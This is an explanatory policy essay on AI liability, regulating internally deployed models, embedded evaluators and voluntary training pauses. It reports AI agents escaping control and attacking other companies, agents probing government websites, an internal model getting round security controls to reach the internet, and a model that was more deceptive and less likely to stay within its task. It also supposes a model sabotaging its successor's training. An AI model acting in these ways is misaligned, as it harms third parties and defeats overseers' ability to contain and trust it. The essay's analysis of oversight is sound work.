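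Weil wants to replace negligence with strict liability, as the law already does for blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Judges created that doctrine and could extend it to frontier AI without a statute. By February 2026 his framework also included compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026). Legislators would almost certainly have to impose that requirement, as they did for nuclear power.

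Legal scholars disagree about how much weight liability should carry. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main policy problem. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei supports both regulation and liability. The case for having regulation as well is stronger, because Weil's method cannot work if a catastrophe arrives without warning.

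### Acting before mass harm

Several actions in 2026 addressed dangerous capabilities or loss of control directly. The Commerce Department's June letter restricted two Anthropic models because of what they might help attackers do. California sued OpenAI over agents that had escaped its control, and fifteen attorneys general had earlier asked the company to stop its advanced hacking tests. The Federal Trade Commission and the EU's AI Office also demanded information about escaped agents. These officials acted without waiting for mass casualties, so existing law can deal with more than harms already under way.

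Most of these officials, however, acted only after an incident. They learned about the escaped agents after the agents had reached someone else's computers. The June letter is the clearest exception, since it followed a demonstration by researchers, not a known attack. Chip controls also act in advance, but they restrict the hardware that foreign developers can buy. No American action of this kind has focused on biological weapons, perhaps because no known incident has forced officials to pay attention to them.

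Action on smaller harms might also prepare officials for larger ones by giving them staff, evidence and precedents. Iowa's attorney general, for example, had been preparing for a possible chatbot case for months before leading the fifteen-state letter after the Hugging Face attack. California's office had dealt with OpenAI over its restructuring a year before suing over the company's tests. Knowing the company probably helped, but both offices might have acted anyway.

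Evidence gathered for one purpose can serve another. For example, the sworn testimony from Musk's failed lawsuit could help a regulator decide how far to trust OpenAI's safety assurances.

Precedents seem to transfer less well from current harms to catastrophic risk. A ruling that a chatbot is a product does little to help someone suing over an experiment on a model that nobody can buy. Governments can also lose expertise when the people who have it leave. Iowa, for example, sought to hire outside lawyers for its OpenAI investigation, and they may take much of what they learn with them when the case ends.

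### Models that never leave the company

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely, and some people have suggested keeping future ones for internal use. That would make misuse by the public less likely but would do little about loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

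Internal models can be more dangerous than public versions of the same system. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot normally can't do.

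Outsiders learn about public models from users, researchers and competitors. Internal deployment produces almost no such signals, so officials may not know which models exist or what they can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company that does not properly assess its models beforehand may itself discover dangerous abilities only after something goes wrong.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. An agency may need facts about a model to show that its rules apply, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the rules apply. Consumer protection investigators can avoid part of this problem because their subpoena powers cover ordinary businesses, whatever a model's capabilities. But they still have to suspect something and know what to ask for. OpenAI's agents gave them a reason to ask by attacking another company. A model that quietly introduced flaws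 into its successor's training might harm nobody outside the company for months, leaving investigators with no such reason to ask.

Statutes written for frontier AI have similar gaps. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers assess the risks of internal use and send officials confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must review those assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that term. The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and officials have no independent way to check them. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it daily in February and have a substantially different system by March without having to update officials before the next quarterly summary.

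Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most models that companies use internally, because putting a system into service for the company's "own use" can bring it under the Act. But developers owe the AI Office a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. Before that, the Office mainly receives reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety procedures. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors at power plants who have live access to monitoring data.

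Developers have begun to admit some outside evaluators voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure area on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

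These evaluators could see much of what the table above lists as required for loss of control. Transluce had already shown that it would report bad news. In September it said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. But embedded evaluators have no legal power to stop a training run, and the company that admits them can end the arrangement.

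OpenAI says it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolated test environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. No American statute clearly requires such documentation.

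### Voluntary delays

Companies have sometimes restrained their own frontier models more directly than any regulator has. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had paused training in July after the Hugging Face attack, and it paused again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) instead links the pause to an internal model that got round security controls to reach the internet.

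On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within an authorised task and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Both failings are directly relevant to loss of control. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally.

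Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company needed time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

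The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so its staff could keep improving their methods.

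Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. He proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Lifland calculated the delay to two earlier milestones.

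| Waiting period, applied to each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

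If Anthropic used its six-week delay to protect its model weights better, it may have made theft much less likely without slowing AI progress at all. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the security improved.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as releases. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

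Existing law gives voluntary promises a little force. Anthropic could face a deception case if it falsely said it was observing its experimental 14-day wait, but it could lawfully end the experiment at any time if it said so publicly.
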